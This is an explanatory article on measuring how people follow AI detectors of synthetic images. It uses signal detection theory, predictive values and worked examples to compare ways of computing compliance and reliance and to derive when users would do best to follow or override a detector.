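# Compliance and reliance: measuring how people use AI detectors of synthetic images

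## What a detector tells its user, and two ways of following it

An AI detector of synthetic images is a classifier, a program that labels a picture "synthetic" or "real". Social media platforms run detectors on what people post, journalists run them on pictures they want to verify, and members of the public can upload suspicious photographs to them. People usually see both the photograph and the label, then decide whether to believe the picture. Compliance measures what they decide when the detector labels an image synthetic, and reliance measures what they decide when it labels an image real. Both terms come from research on alarms and warning lights, where researchers worried that people ignore some warnings and stop checking when no warning comes.

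### The four outcomes

A detector flags an image by labeling it synthetic and clears an image by labeling it real, whether or not the label is correct. Since the image is either synthetic or real, there are four possible outcomes.

| | Detector flags the image | Detector clears the image |
|---|---|---|
| **Image is synthetic** | hit | missed fake |
| **Image is real** | false alarm | correct clearance |

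The rows describe the detector's performance. Its hit rate is the share of synthetic images that it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of real images that it flags. A user knows whether the detector flagged an image but not whether the image is synthetic, so she knows its column but not its row. For a flagged image, she needs the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of flagged images that are synthetic. For a cleared image, she needs the negative predictive value (NPV), which is the share of cleared images that are real.

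Predictive values change with the base rate, the share of all images that are synthetic, even when the detector stays the same. *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma* (2021) pointed out that, as a result, if someone runs a detector over a large population of videos, few of them synthetic, any one video it flags is probably real.

Hit rate and FPR also mix together two properties that are worth separating. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well a person or a detector tells synthetic items from real ones, and a d′ of 0 means guessing. The cutoff, written C, is how much evidence the person or detector needs before answering "synthetic", so a lower C means a greater readiness to give that answer. Both come from signal detection theory, the standard mathematics of yes-or-no judgements under uncertainty:

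d′ = z(hit rate) − z(FPR)

C = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(FPR)]

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. Suppose one person flags 84% of synthetic images and 50% of real ones, and another flags 50% of synthetic images and 16% of real ones. Both have a d′ of about 1, so they tell synthetic images from real ones equally well. They differ only in how suspicious they are, with a C of about −0.5 for the first person and 0.5 for the second.

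Many detectors compute a probability, and whoever runs the program chooses the threshold at which it becomes a label. Some users work from the probability directly. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) describes moderation systems that escalate a post in proportion to the score, so the score itself serves as a degree of trust.

A cutoff can shift across a whole population. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) compared how people judged voice recordings in 2021 and in 2026. Listeners caught almost the same share of the fakes in both years (72.9% and then 71.2%), but in 2026 they doubted genuine recordings more often. Greater suspicion alone would also have raised the share of fakes caught, which suggests that the fakes had become harder to detect. The paper's breakdown fits this, since listeners caught only 65.4% of the fakes from commercial services and newer language-model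 systems, against 74.9% from older systems. The participants were volunteers in an online game, so the size of the shift in the wider public is uncertain.

### What people and detectors achieve alone

People often fail to recognise AI-generated content unaided. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) attributes these failures to flawed rules of thumb, such as treating a familiar topic or the use of the first person as a sign of a human author. It also warns that automated detectors are often inaccurate. Finding out whether a given tool would do better than a given person therefore requires testing both on the same items.

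In *Is this real?*, a large study published in the journal *Cognitive Research* in January 2026, Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues showed 2,203 students 200 faces each. Half were photographs and half were made by StyleGAN2, an image generator. The students flagged 31% of the synthetic faces and 33% of the real ones, so they could not tell the two apart. One detector was right about 97% of the synthetic faces and 97% of the real ones, and a second was right about 79% of all the faces.

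With video the order reversed, and people did better than the detectors. Another 1,901 students watched 70 ten-second clips of people talking, half of them deepfakes, and got 63% right. They caught half of the fakes and wrongly flagged a quarter of the genuine clips. The better of two video detectors got 49% right and the other 39%. The better one labelled most clips synthetic, flagging 83% of the fakes and 86% of the genuine clips.

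Pehlivanoglu and colleagues suggest that movement and timing give people cues that the detectors use less well. The choice of detectors also matters. The clips came from a 2020 dataset, and the researchers used ready-made detectors, deliberately excluding some that had been trained on that dataset. Excluding them was right for a fair test, but it means that the 49% describes older programs on unfamiliar footage and should not be taken as the upper limit of what machines can do with video.

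That paper reverses the vocabulary by using "positive" to mean real, so its 69% "false positive rate" for people is the share of synthetic faces they accepted. *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026) does the same, and its false positive rate of 26.68% is the share of manipulated clips that viewers took for authentic. That is about half the share that the Florida students accepted on video, but such numbers depend heavily on the clips.

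*Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* (Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian, 2026) reports a similar result from a broader comparison, of 200 people and 95 detectors on video. On a standard benchmark of YouTube footage, people averaged 74.3% and detectors 61.0%. On home recordings that volunteers made with their phones, people averaged 78.4% and detectors 53.7%, barely better than chance. The 95 detectors were 32 designs, each trained on up to three datasets, so the average includes many detectors whose training data matched the test videos poorly. A careful buyer might therefore do better than the average on the benchmark, but nearly all the detectors scored around 50% on the phone recordings. People's errors were mostly fakes they accepted as genuine, while the detectors' errors were mostly genuine videos they flagged as fake.

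The 97% for still images in *Is this real?* does not carry over to other material, so it is not a strong argument for handing the job to a machine. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, gathered 200 genuine photographs from public repositories and web searches. They chose the sort that people submit in consumer disputes, such as photographs of dented cars, spoiled food, receipts and parcels on doorsteps. They then had six recent image generators produce a counterpart to each one. The fakes were made for the study rather than collected from the web, but the generators are ones that people use, and the genuine photographs were not studio shots.

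Three purpose-built detectors rarely flagged a real photograph in this set, but they detected only 0%, 1.2% and 9.2% of the synthetic pictures. The one that detected 1.2% is CNNDetect (Wang et al., 2020), very probably the same network that scored 97% on the StyleGAN2 faces. In an even mix of real and synthetic pictures like these, its "real" label would be right about half of the time.

The 136 untrained adults in the experiment did better, but they still caught only 65.4% of the synthetic images and wrongly doubted 35.8% of the real ones. They caught 93.0% of the images made by Qwen-Image-Plus but only 48.5% of those made by Gemini-3-Pro-Image. They rejected just over half of the genuine receipts, often because of creases and warping that are normal in thermal paper.

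Tan and colleagues also tested four general-purpose multimodal models, chatbots that accept images, from the generation current in late 2025. The models never called a real photograph synthetic in 800 judgements, but they missed between 42% and 68% of the fakes, partly because their cutoff for calling an image synthetic was extreme. When the researchers ignored the labels and used each model's stated confidence to rank images by how synthetic they looked, Gemini-3-Flash placed a synthetic image above a real one 81% of the time, against 69% for people, and only one of the four models ranked worse than people did. The labels therefore left out much of the information the models had about which images were fake. Taking the confidence ratings at face value would not have helped a user either. People were more often right when they felt surer, but GPT-5.1 was right 65% of the time at a confidence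 of 5 out of 7 and 29% of the time at 7.

A single accuracy figure can mislead users, because how far they should follow a detector can differ between its two labels. On the dispute photographs, users would have done well to believe every "synthetic" label from the multimodal models and to be suspicious of every "real" label. The video detector flagged nearly everything, so its "synthetic" label gave users almost no information. How far people actually follow a detector can also differ between the two labels.

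People and machines make errors that only partly overlap, so combining their judgements may help. Postiglione and colleagues averaged the judgements of many people and many detectors and reached 94.1% on the benchmark, against 89.0% for a crowd of people alone. On the phone recordings, adding the detectors did not help (92.4% against 92.8%). But a formula combined the judgements in that study, and no participant saw a detector's label. In ordinary use, people must weigh the detector's output against their own judgement, and they may do this badly or refuse to do it. Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, found that 47 listeners did worse than chance at marking fully synthetic speech, and they note that people who do not trust a detection tool tend to disregard its output altogether.

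### Acting on an alarm, and staying passive without one

Researchers in human factors, who study how people work with machines, met the same problem in warning systems long before deepfakes. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, Meyer (2001) gave students a visual task that resembled running a simulated production plant, with a warning indicator to help them. He varied how valid the warnings were and how close they appeared to the item being judged. The students only partly adjusted to the warnings' validity. They kept responding to worthless warnings until the end of the experiment, and found them hardest to ignore when the display merged the warning with the information they were judging. Based on the pattern of responses, Meyer suggested a "possible distinction" between two dimensions of trust in a warning system, which he called compliance and reliance.

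Three years later, Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, built the distinction into a general framework and described compliance and reliance as forms of response. His example was a cockpit light that warns of carburettor ice, which can stop the engine. A pilot complies with the light by acting when it comes on, and relies on it by flying on without checking for ice because it is off.

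The change from "trust" to "response" matters for measurement because researchers can count what people do after a warning without knowing how they feel about it. Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016), in *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, reviewed the later research and treated compliance and reliance as observable behaviour, with no claim about its psychological cause. They had good reason to, because some people in those studies reported high trust in an automated system but chose to work by hand, while others reported low trust but used a poor system anyway, particularly under a heavy workload.

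When a cockpit warning light stays off, relying on it means carrying on as before, and Drnec and colleagues add that this reliance is often tacit. An image detector that doesn't flag an image usually displays the word "real". This makes reliance easier to observe, because the user responds to a visible label in both cases and a researcher can count agreement with each, though there are several competing formulas for doing so. But "real" sounds like a finding, which encourages a stronger belief than the detector can support. *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma* points out that detectors cannot confirm that media are genuine, and that they will probably miss fakes from a generator that their training did not cover. One of the three purpose-built detectors that Tan and colleagues tested classified all 1,200 synthetic images as real, which gave no more information than an unlit warning light would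 have.

The meaning of "reliance" also changes. Much AI research uses the word for following any advice from a system, so "overreliance" includes believing a false alarm as well as believing that a missed fake is real. In the warning literature, it covers only the missed fake, and believing a false alarm is a matter of compliance. Drnec and colleagues define reliance in this narrow sense but also write of users who decide to "rely on" imperfect automation in general. "Dependence" is a safer name for the general habit, and it leaves "reliance" for images the detector labels "real". Someone who accepts every "synthetic" label but checks every "real" one herself has high compliance and low reliance, and a single dependence score would place her somewhere in the middle.

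## Three ways to compute the two measures

To compute compliance, a researcher has to decide which images to count. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of AI Performance, Perceived Risk, and Trust on Human Dependence*, showed people real and synthetic faces, each with a detector's label. They define compliance as the number of "synthetic images identified as synthetic" divided by the number of images that the detector labelled synthetic. Reliance is the number of real images that the participant identified as real divided by the number of images that the detector labelled real.

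The numerator of this fraction counts only images that are actually synthetic, while the denominator counts every image the detector flagged, including real ones it flagged by mistake. A reader can apply the definition as written, or assume that the researchers meant a slightly different numerator or a slightly different denominator. The resulting three versions of each measure can give quite different scores for the same behaviour.

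### One user, three scores

Suppose a user judges 100 synthetic and 100 real images with a detector's help. The detector flags 80 of the synthetic images and 10 of the real ones, and clears the rest. The user follows the detector's verdict when she calls a flagged image synthetic or a cleared image real.

| Outcome | Images | Verdicts the user follows | Following rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit (synthetic, flagged) | 80 | 64 | 0.80 |
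| False alarm (real, flagged) | 10 | 6 | 0.60 |
| Correct clearance (real, cleared) | 90 | 81 | 0.90 |
| Missed fake (synthetic, cleared) | 20 | 15 | 0.75 |

The literal version applies the definition as written, dividing the 64 hits that she called synthetic by all 90 flagged images. The agreement version still divides by 90, but adds the 6 false alarms that she believed to the 64 hits, since she followed the detector there too. The correct-verdict version divides the 64 hits that she called synthetic by the 80 hits alone.

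| Version | Compliance | Reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | hits followed ÷ all flagged images = 64/90 = 0.71 | correct clearances followed ÷ all cleared images = 81/110 = 0.74 |
| Agreement | flagged images called "synthetic" ÷ all flagged images = 70/90 = 0.78 | cleared images called "real" ÷ all cleared images = 96/110 = 0.87 |
| Correct-verdict | hits followed ÷ all hits = 64/80 = 0.80 | correct clearances followed ÷ all correct clearances = 81/90 = 0.90 |

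Agreement is closest to what "compliance" and "reliance" meant in research on alarms. *Measures of Reliance and Compliance in Aided Visual Scanning* (Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, 2013) defines both by whether people act as the alarm suggests, regardless of whether the alarm is right.

Some tasks allow only the agreement version. Boubin, Rusnock and Bindewald (2017), in *Quantifying Compliance and Reliance Trust Behaviors to Influence Trust in Human-Automation Teams*, had 36 people play a game in which they steered spaceships to planets. If a player left a ship alone for two seconds, the program drew a route for it. Nobody had marked each route as correct or incorrect, so the measures could not be based on correct verdicts. Compliance was the share of the program's routes that the player did not redraw, and reliance was the share of first routes that the player left the program to draw. When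 the program imitated the player's own style of drawing, mean compliance was 79.3% and mean reliance was 69.5%. When it drew wavy routes that might miss the planet, the means were 63.8% and 59.5%.

A researcher who knows which of an image detector's verdicts were right can report how often users followed it in each of four cases: correct flags, false alarms, correct clearances and misses. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) reports all four rates for an alarm. This is the most informative way to publish such data, because any of the three versions can be calculated from the four rates and the number of images behind each. Recovering the four rates takes more than one score. In the example, agreement compliance minus literal compliance is 70/90 − 64/90 = 6/90, which is the share of flagged images that were false alarms the user believed, and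 neither score gives that figure by itself.

### How the detector's accuracy gets into the user's score

The literal and correct-verdict versions have the same top, so one is a multiple of the other:

hits followed ÷ flagged images = (hits ÷ flagged images) × (hits followed ÷ hits)

The first factor on the right is the detector's positive predictive value (PPV), and the same step works for cleared images with the negative predictive value (NPV). Therefore:

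literal compliance = PPV × correct-verdict compliance

literal reliance = NPV × correct-verdict reliance

In the example, the PPV is 80/90, or 0.89, and 0.89 × 0.80 = 0.71. The NPV is 90/110, or 0.82, and 0.82 × 0.90 = 0.74.

A correct-verdict score cannot exceed 1, so the literal score cannot exceed the predictive value. No user of this detector could score above 0.89 for literal compliance or 0.82 for literal reliance. A user who believed every label would reach both limits. So would a user who ignored the labels but knew the truth about every image, because she too would call all 80 hits synthetic and all 90 correct clearances real. The correct-verdict version doesn't distinguish these two users either, since both score 1. Agreement does distinguish them, because the believer scores 1 on both measures, while the user who knows the truth scores 0.89 for compliance and 0.82 for reliance.

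The literal score also changes when the user's readiness to follow right or wrong verdicts does not. Suppose a better detector flags 90 of the synthetic images and none of the real ones, while the user keeps the same four following rates. Her literal compliance rises from 0.71 to 0.80 and her literal reliance from 0.74 to 0.82. Someone comparing the two detectors on this measure might wrongly conclude that users trust the better one more. The agreement scores rise only slightly, from 0.78 to 0.80 for compliance and from 0.87 to 0.89 for reliance, because the better detector makes fewer errors and she follows errors less often than correct verdicts. If she followed both equally often, agreement would not change.

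The base rate has the same effect, and here the detector need not change either. As Meyer and colleagues explain, one can compute the PPV from the hit rate, the FPR and the base rate with Bayes's theorem:

PPV = (hit rate × base rate) ÷ [hit rate × base rate + FPR × (1 − base rate)]

If 20 of the 200 images were synthetic instead of 100, the original detector would produce 16 hits and 18 false alarms, and its PPV would drop to 0.47. The same user's literal compliance would then be 0.38, her agreement compliance 0.69, and her correct-verdict compliance still 0.80. Researchers therefore cannot directly compare literal scores from experiments that used different mixes of images, and should be careful when comparing agreement scores too.

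The three versions can give very different values for the same data, as in an experiment by Dixon and colleagues. Students watched a hard-to-read gauge and pressed a key when it left its safe range, while also doing a tracking task with a joystick. For one group, a synthesised voice announced a failure on 72 of the 80 trials, and 32 of those alerts were false. Dixon and colleagues report that these students agreed with 93% of the true alerts and 35% of the false ones. Their compliance is therefore 0.52 in the literal version, 0.67 in the agreement version and 0.93 in the correct-verdict version. A reader who saw only the 0.52 might think that the students had ignored half of the real failures.

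Another group had an aid that gave no false alerts but was silent on 72 trials, 32 of which contained a failure. The students agreed with 82% of the correct silences and only 5% of the wrong ones. Their reliance is 0.46, 0.48 or 0.82, depending on the method. The literal and agreement versions are nearly equal because the students caught almost every failure the aid missed, which left little mistaken agreement to add to the numerator.

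### From following rates to accuracy

A person who follows a verdict is right when the verdict is right, and a person who overrides it is right when the verdict is wrong. With only two possible answers, that is enough to compute the user's accuracy:

accuracy = (hits followed + false alarms overridden + correct clearances followed + missed fakes overridden) ÷ all images

In terms of the four following rates, the user in the example gets

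(80 × 0.80 + 10 × 0.40 + 90 × 0.90 + 20 × 0.25) ÷ 200 = (64 + 4 + 81 + 5) ÷ 200 = 77%

The detector alone is right about 170 of the 200 images, or 85%. The user corrected 9 of its 30 errors but also overturned 25 of its correct verdicts, so she got 16 fewer images right than the detector alone, a loss that her agreement scores don't show.

A second user could have exactly the same agreement scores and beat the detector:

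| | User in the example | Second user |
|---|---|---|
| Hits followed | 64 of 80 | 70 of 80 |
| False alarms followed | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Correct clearances followed | 81 of 90 | 90 of 90 |
| Missed fakes followed | 15 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Agreement compliance | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Agreement reliance | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy | 77% | 92% |

Both users label 70 flagged images "synthetic" and 96 cleared images "real". The second user is better at choosing when to disagree with the detector. A user who made the worst possible choices, overriding only correct verdicts, could have the same agreement scores and be right 68% of the time.

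In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) worked out the general relationship between adherence and final accuracy. They define "adherence" as the share of all AI recommendations that a person accepts, which is the agreement version with flagged and cleared images pooled. If an AI is right 70% of the time and a user accepts 70% of its recommendations, final accuracy can be anywhere from 40% to 100%. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) had already given a similar example, in which AI accuracy and acceptance are both 66.7% and final accuracy can be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%.

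When adherence lies between the AI's error rate and its accuracy, the limits that Schoeffer and colleagues derive are:

lowest accuracy = AI accuracy + adherence − 100%

highest accuracy = 100% − AI accuracy + adherence

The user in the example accepts 166 of 200 verdicts, or 83%, from a detector that is 85% accurate. Her accuracy could therefore have been anything from 68% to 98%. Reporting agreement separately for flagged and cleared images narrows this range a little but still leaves it very wide. She accepts 96 clearances, and at most 90 of them can be right, so the ceiling drops to the second user's 92%.

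Under the same framework, someone who accepts 83% of the verdicts with no idea which are wrong would be expected to reach 73% accuracy. The user reached 77%, so she has some ability to spot the detector's errors. She followed 85% of its correct verdicts and 70% of its wrong ones. This ability is too weak to make up for the correct verdicts she overturned.

The students with the faulty alarms, by contrast, could read the gauge themselves, although it was difficult. Their following rates imply an accuracy of about 82% with the aid that gave false alerts and 89% with the aid that missed failures, even though each aid was right on only 60% of trials. Students with no aid did at least as well, so disagreeing with a tool does little harm when users can check the evidence themselves.

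Like agreement, correct-verdict scores do not determine a user's accuracy, because they leave out how the user responds to the detector's mistakes. Someone who followed 64 of the 80 hits and 81 of the 90 correct clearances, as in the example, would be right 72.5% of the time if she also accepted every wrong verdict and 87.5% of the time if she rejected them all.

Much of the research on AI advice handles this by reporting results for correct and incorrect advice separately. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that tried to measure whether people follow AI advice when they should. Eight reported an "agreement fraction", the share of decisions in which the user agreed with the AI, but Raees and Papangelis object that it does not show whether the agreement was appropriate. Thirteen reported "over-reliance" (accepting incorrect advice), and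 eight reported "under-reliance" (rejecting correct advice). The user in the example accepts 21 of 30 wrong verdicts and rejects 25 of 170 correct ones, so over-reliance is 70% and under-reliance is about 15%. Under-reliance is therefore 1 minus a correct-verdict score, except that it pools flagged and cleared images, which compliance and reliance keep separate.

Another weakness of agreement is that people can agree with a detector without being influenced by it. If a user would have called an image synthetic anyway, her compliance score still rises when the detector flags it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) makes this point about AI advice in general, noting that reliance cannot be inferred when a person's first judgement already matches the advice. Several researchers therefore count only disagreements. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines the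 level of reliance as the probability that someone chooses the AI's recommendation when it differs from the human one. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) counts how often users switched when their initial decision differed from the AI's. Both approaches need a human judgement to compare with the AI's, which an experiment does not collect if it shows the image and the label together and asks for a single answer.

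### Which version Zhou and colleagues report

The cap on the literal version lets us test how Zhou and colleagues computed their scores. They had no working detector and assigned the labels themselves. Each participant judged two sets of 32 faces, and in each set the labels were 8 hits, 8 false alarms, 8 correct clearances and 8 missed fakes. Half of the 16 flagged faces were synthetic and half of the 16 cleared faces were real, so the PPV and NPV were both 0.5.

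Under the literal reading, no participant could have scored above 0.5 on either measure, so no average could exceed 0.5 either. But the paper's four mean compliance scores range from 0.53 to 0.63, and its four mean reliance scores from 0.67 to 0.74. To produce even the lowest of these means, participants would have had to follow 106% of the hits. The researchers therefore cannot have used the formula as written, at least if its numerator counts only images that the detector had flagged or cleared.

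The wording allows one more reading, in which the top of the compliance fraction includes every synthetic face that a participant recognised, even those that the detector had cleared. Each set contained 16 synthetic faces and 16 flagged ones, so this score could reach 1 and the cap would not apply. But it would be the participant's own hit rate, regardless of how the detector had labelled each face. The average of compliance and reliance would then be the participants' accuracy, and the results would put that between 63% and 68%. This is implausibly high, because the faces came from a dataset by Nightingale and Farid, whose 2022 paper described such faces as indistinguishable from real ones, and labels that were right half of the time could not have helped.

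Of the two remaining methods, agreement and correct-verdict, the researchers' wording favours agreement. They write of "the ratio of humans following the decisions" of the AI, and in a later analysis they describe compliance as the case where the AI identified an image as synthetic and the participant's decision was consistent with that. Neither phrase limits the count to correct verdicts. The numbers fit both methods, since a mean of 0.53 could be the share of all flagged faces that people called synthetic or the share among correctly flagged faces alone.

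The choice between the two versions may not matter much for these faces. With as many false alarms as hits, agreement compliance is the average of how often participants followed the detector after hits and how often they did so after false alarms. If participants could not tell a correct label from a wrong one, these two rates would be about the same, and so would the two versions. The rates, and therefore the versions, would differ for material on which people can catch the detector's mistakes, as the rates did for the students who agreed with 93% of the true alerts and 35% of the false ones.

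## How much a user should follow the detector

When a detector flags an image, the probability that the image is synthetic is the detector's positive predictive value (PPV). When it clears an image, the probability that the image is real is its negative predictive value (NPV). False alarms occur only among flagged images and missed fakes only among cleared ones, so a user should set her compliance by the PPV and her reliance by the NPV. If a detector's flags are usually right but its clearances are often wrong, she should have high compliance and low reliance.

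Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, write that operators can learn an alarm's predictive values from experience, but not its hit rate or false positive rate. An operator sees how often an alarm turns out to be justified. Someone who checks pictures online has less to learn from, because she may never find out which were real.

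### Base rates and thresholds

Bayes's theorem, which gave the PPV earlier, also gives the NPV from the hit rate, the FPR and the base rate:

NPV = [(1 − FPR) × (1 − base rate)] ÷ [(1 − FPR) × (1 − base rate) + (1 − hit rate) × base rate]

Here are the predictive values of two detectors that both catch 90% of synthetic images:

| FPR | Base rate | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 0.75 | 0.88 |
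| 30% | 5% | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| 3% | 50% | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 3% | 5% | 0.61 | 0.99 |

The fall from 0.75 to 0.14 is easier to follow in counts. Among 1,000 images of which 50 are synthetic, the detector with the 30% FPR flags 45 synthetic images and 285 of the 950 real ones, so only 45 of its 330 flags are right. The NPV rises because there are fewer fakes to miss. A user should therefore comply less and rely more as synthetic images become rarer. Experiments often use an even mix of real and synthetic images, so the level of compliance that suits their participants would be too high wherever fakes are rare.

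The table also shows that a higher FPR lowers the PPV a lot and the NPV only a little. At equal base rates, raising the FPR from 3% to 30% cuts the NPV from 0.91 to 0.88. But this holds only if the hit rate stays at 90%, which makes the detector with the higher FPR a worse detector.

A detector's FPR can also rise because someone has lowered its threshold for flagging images. A detector with a d′ of 2 catches only 55% of synthetic images at a threshold that gives a 3% FPR, but 93% at one that gives a 30% FPR. With equal numbers of real and synthetic images, this change lowers its PPV from 0.95 to 0.76, much as before, but raises its NPV from 0.68 to 0.91. Its "real" label becomes better evidence because it now clears only images that show hardly any sign of synthesis. Users should therefore comply less with its flags and rely more on its clearances. This means that users can't tell which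 of two detectors' clearances to trust more just from knowing which has the higher FPR.

### The ideal cutoff

Predictive values would be enough to decide how much to follow the detector only if the user could not see the picture. A user who can see it has to combine her own evidence with the detector's label. Signal detection theory gives the best way to do this, and Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, set it out for any alarm with two possible outputs.

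Suppose the detector has flagged an image. Before she looks, the odds that it is synthetic are PPV ÷ (1 − PPV). Her look then gives her an impression, and some impressions are more common with synthetic images than with real ones. Call the ratio of the two frequencies L, so that L = 3 means an impression three times as common among synthetic images. Her new odds are the old odds multiplied by L. She should answer "synthetic" if the expected cost of accepting a fake now exceeds the expected cost of doubting a real image, which is the case when

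L > U × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV

where U is the cost of doubting a real image divided by the cost of accepting a fake. If correct answers also bring benefits, each cost is the difference between being right and being wrong about that kind of image, as in the version that Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, use. For a cleared image, the odds that it is synthetic start at (1 − NPV) ÷ NPV, and the rest is the same.

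In the standard model, her impressions follow two normal curves whose centres lie d′ apart, and L at any point equals e raised to d′ times the distance from the midpoint between them. Taking logarithms turns the rule into two cutoffs:

C after a flag = ln[U × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] ÷ d′

C after a clearance = ln[U × NPV ÷ (1 − NPV)] ÷ d′

With an informative detector, the user's cutoff C is lower after a flag than after a clearance, so she needs less evidence to call a flagged image synthetic. The two cutoffs are further apart when her own d′ is smaller, because someone who sees little difference between real and synthetic images should rarely overrule the label.

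A user with a d′ of 0 cannot tell fake images from real ones by eye, so she has no basis for following some of the detector's flags or clearances and not others. She should follow every flag if the PPV (the share of flagged images that are fake) exceeds U ÷ (1 + U), and otherwise none, where U is the harm of doubting a real image divided by the harm of accepting a fake. She should follow every clearance if the NPV (the share of cleared images that are real) exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + U), and otherwise none. If the two errors are equally harmful, both thresholds are 0.5. If accepting a fake is five times as harmful as doubting a real image, she should follow flags if the PPV exceeds 0.17, but clearances only if the NPV exceeds 0.83.

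### Applying it to the 200-image example

The user in the earlier example, whose detector had a PPV of 0.89 and an NPV of 0.82, was not good at spotting fakes. She called 80% of the hits and 60% of the false alarms synthetic, which gives a d′ of z(0.80) − z(0.60), or about 0.6. Her answers on the cleared images imply about the same d′. With that sensitivity and no detector, she would classify 62% of an even mix of real and synthetic images correctly.

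After a flag, the odds are 8 to 1 that the image is synthetic. If the two errors are equally bad, she should override the flag only when her impression is more than eight times as common with real images as with synthetic ones. Her cutoff is then −3.5, and only about one real image in 1,300 looks genuine enough to her to fall below it. After a clearance, the odds are 4.5 to 1 that the image is real, and her cutoff should be 2.5. Only 1.4% of the missed fakes would look suspicious enough to exceed it.

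The user should follow nearly every verdict, which would make her right 85% of the time, the same as the detector alone. She was right only 77% of the time when she used her own judgement more freely.

The ideal compliance and reliance for the same detector differ considerably with the circumstances, as the table shows for the agreement version. All rows except the second assume an even mix.

| User and circumstances | Ideal compliance | Ideal reliance | Accuracy |
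|---|---|---|---|
| d′ = 0.6, equal costs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 85% |
| The same, but only 10% of images are synthetic | 0.42 | 1.00 | 92% |
| d′ = 0.6, accepting a fake costs five times as much | 1.00 | 0.51 | 72% |
| d′ = 0.6, doubting a real image costs five times as much | 0.84 | 1.00 | 81% |
| d′ = 2, equal costs | 0.93 | 0.86 | 91% |
| d′ = 2, equal costs, but the missed fakes fool her too | 0.93 | 1.00 | 87% |

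When 10% of the images are synthetic, slightly more than half of the detector's flags are false alarms, so even a user who is bad at spotting fakes should judge flagged images mostly for herself. If she followed every verdict, she would be right 89% of the time, compared with 90% if she called every image real.

A newspaper's picture editor might consider publishing a fake five times as bad as rejecting a genuine photograph. She should then reject about half of the images that the detector clears. Her accuracy drops to 72%, but if a wrongly rejected photograph counts as one point and an accepted fake as five, her errors over the 200 images total about 82 points, against 110 for someone who follows every verdict. A moderator who deletes flagged posts might instead consider deleting a genuine image worse than leaving up a fake. She should then override some flags and accept every image that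 the detector clears. Accuracy is a fair test of how well someone uses a detector only when both kinds of error matter equally.

Changing the relative harm of the two kinds of error moves both cutoffs in the same direction. With this detector, the evidence needed to call a cleared image synthetic is 36 times as strong as the evidence needed for a flagged one (8 × 4.5). Meyer and Kuchar point out that this gap depends only on the quality of the detector. If accepting fakes becomes more harmful, the user becomes readier to say "synthetic" whatever the label, which raises her compliance and lowers her reliance.

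A skilled user and the detector can do better together than either can alone. A user with a d′ of 2 would score 84% and the detector, with a d′ of about 2.1, would score 85%, but together they could reach 91%. Meyer and Kuchar calculated the best possible combined sensitivity for many such pairs and found the largest gains where person and machine were about equally good. Two partners who each have a d′ of 1 can reach about 1.3 together. A person with a d′ of 1 can reach only 2.06 with a machine whose d′ is 2, and only 1.08 with one whose d′ is 0.5. Meyer and Kuchar also note that a yes-or-no output discards information. With a continuous score from the machine, the equal partners could reach 1.41.

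All but the last row of the table assume that the user and the detector err independently once the truth is fixed, so a fake that the detector misses is no more likely than any other fake to fool the user. This may well be false for images, because a fake without visible flaws may also lack the statistical traces that a detector relies on. The last row covers the extreme case, in which the missed fakes look as genuine to the user as real photographs do. Her impression of a cleared image is then useless, and she should accept every clearance, however good she is with other images. If the fakes that the detector misses were instead easier than average for her to spot, she should override it more often than the formulas imply.

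The model also assumes that the label does not affect how well she sees. Meyer and Kuchar mention an experiment whose data suggested otherwise, perhaps because people look more carefully after an alert.

Users can sometimes check an image themselves, for instance by searching for the original photograph. In *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, Schuler (2024) presents a rule for when to make a check that reveals the truth, which he credits to his adviser, Jessie Yang. If a right answer gains as much as a wrong one loses, and a check uses up half that amount, a flag is worth checking when the PPV is between 0.25 and 0.75. Above this range, the person should follow every flag, and below it, ignore every flag. With the same gains and losses, neither the flags nor the clearances in the 200-image example would be worth checking. The rule doesn't account for what a person can tell from a glance at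 the image.

### Probability matching

People may not behave this way. Under a rival description, probability matching, they follow an alarm about as often as it is right, so they would follow an alarm with a PPV of 0.7 about 70% of the time. This lowers accuracy for a user who cannot tell correct alarms from false ones. She would be right on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the alarms, compared with 70% if she followed them all. In the 200-image example, a user who followed a random 89% of the flags and a random 82% of the clearances would be right on 75% of the images instead of 85%.

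In a classic study, *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) reported that about 90% of participants matched their response rates to the expected share of true alarms, while about 10% responded to all of the alarms or none of them. Bliss (1993) had earlier described the design in *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*. In it, 138 students received alarms while working on other tasks, and 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true.

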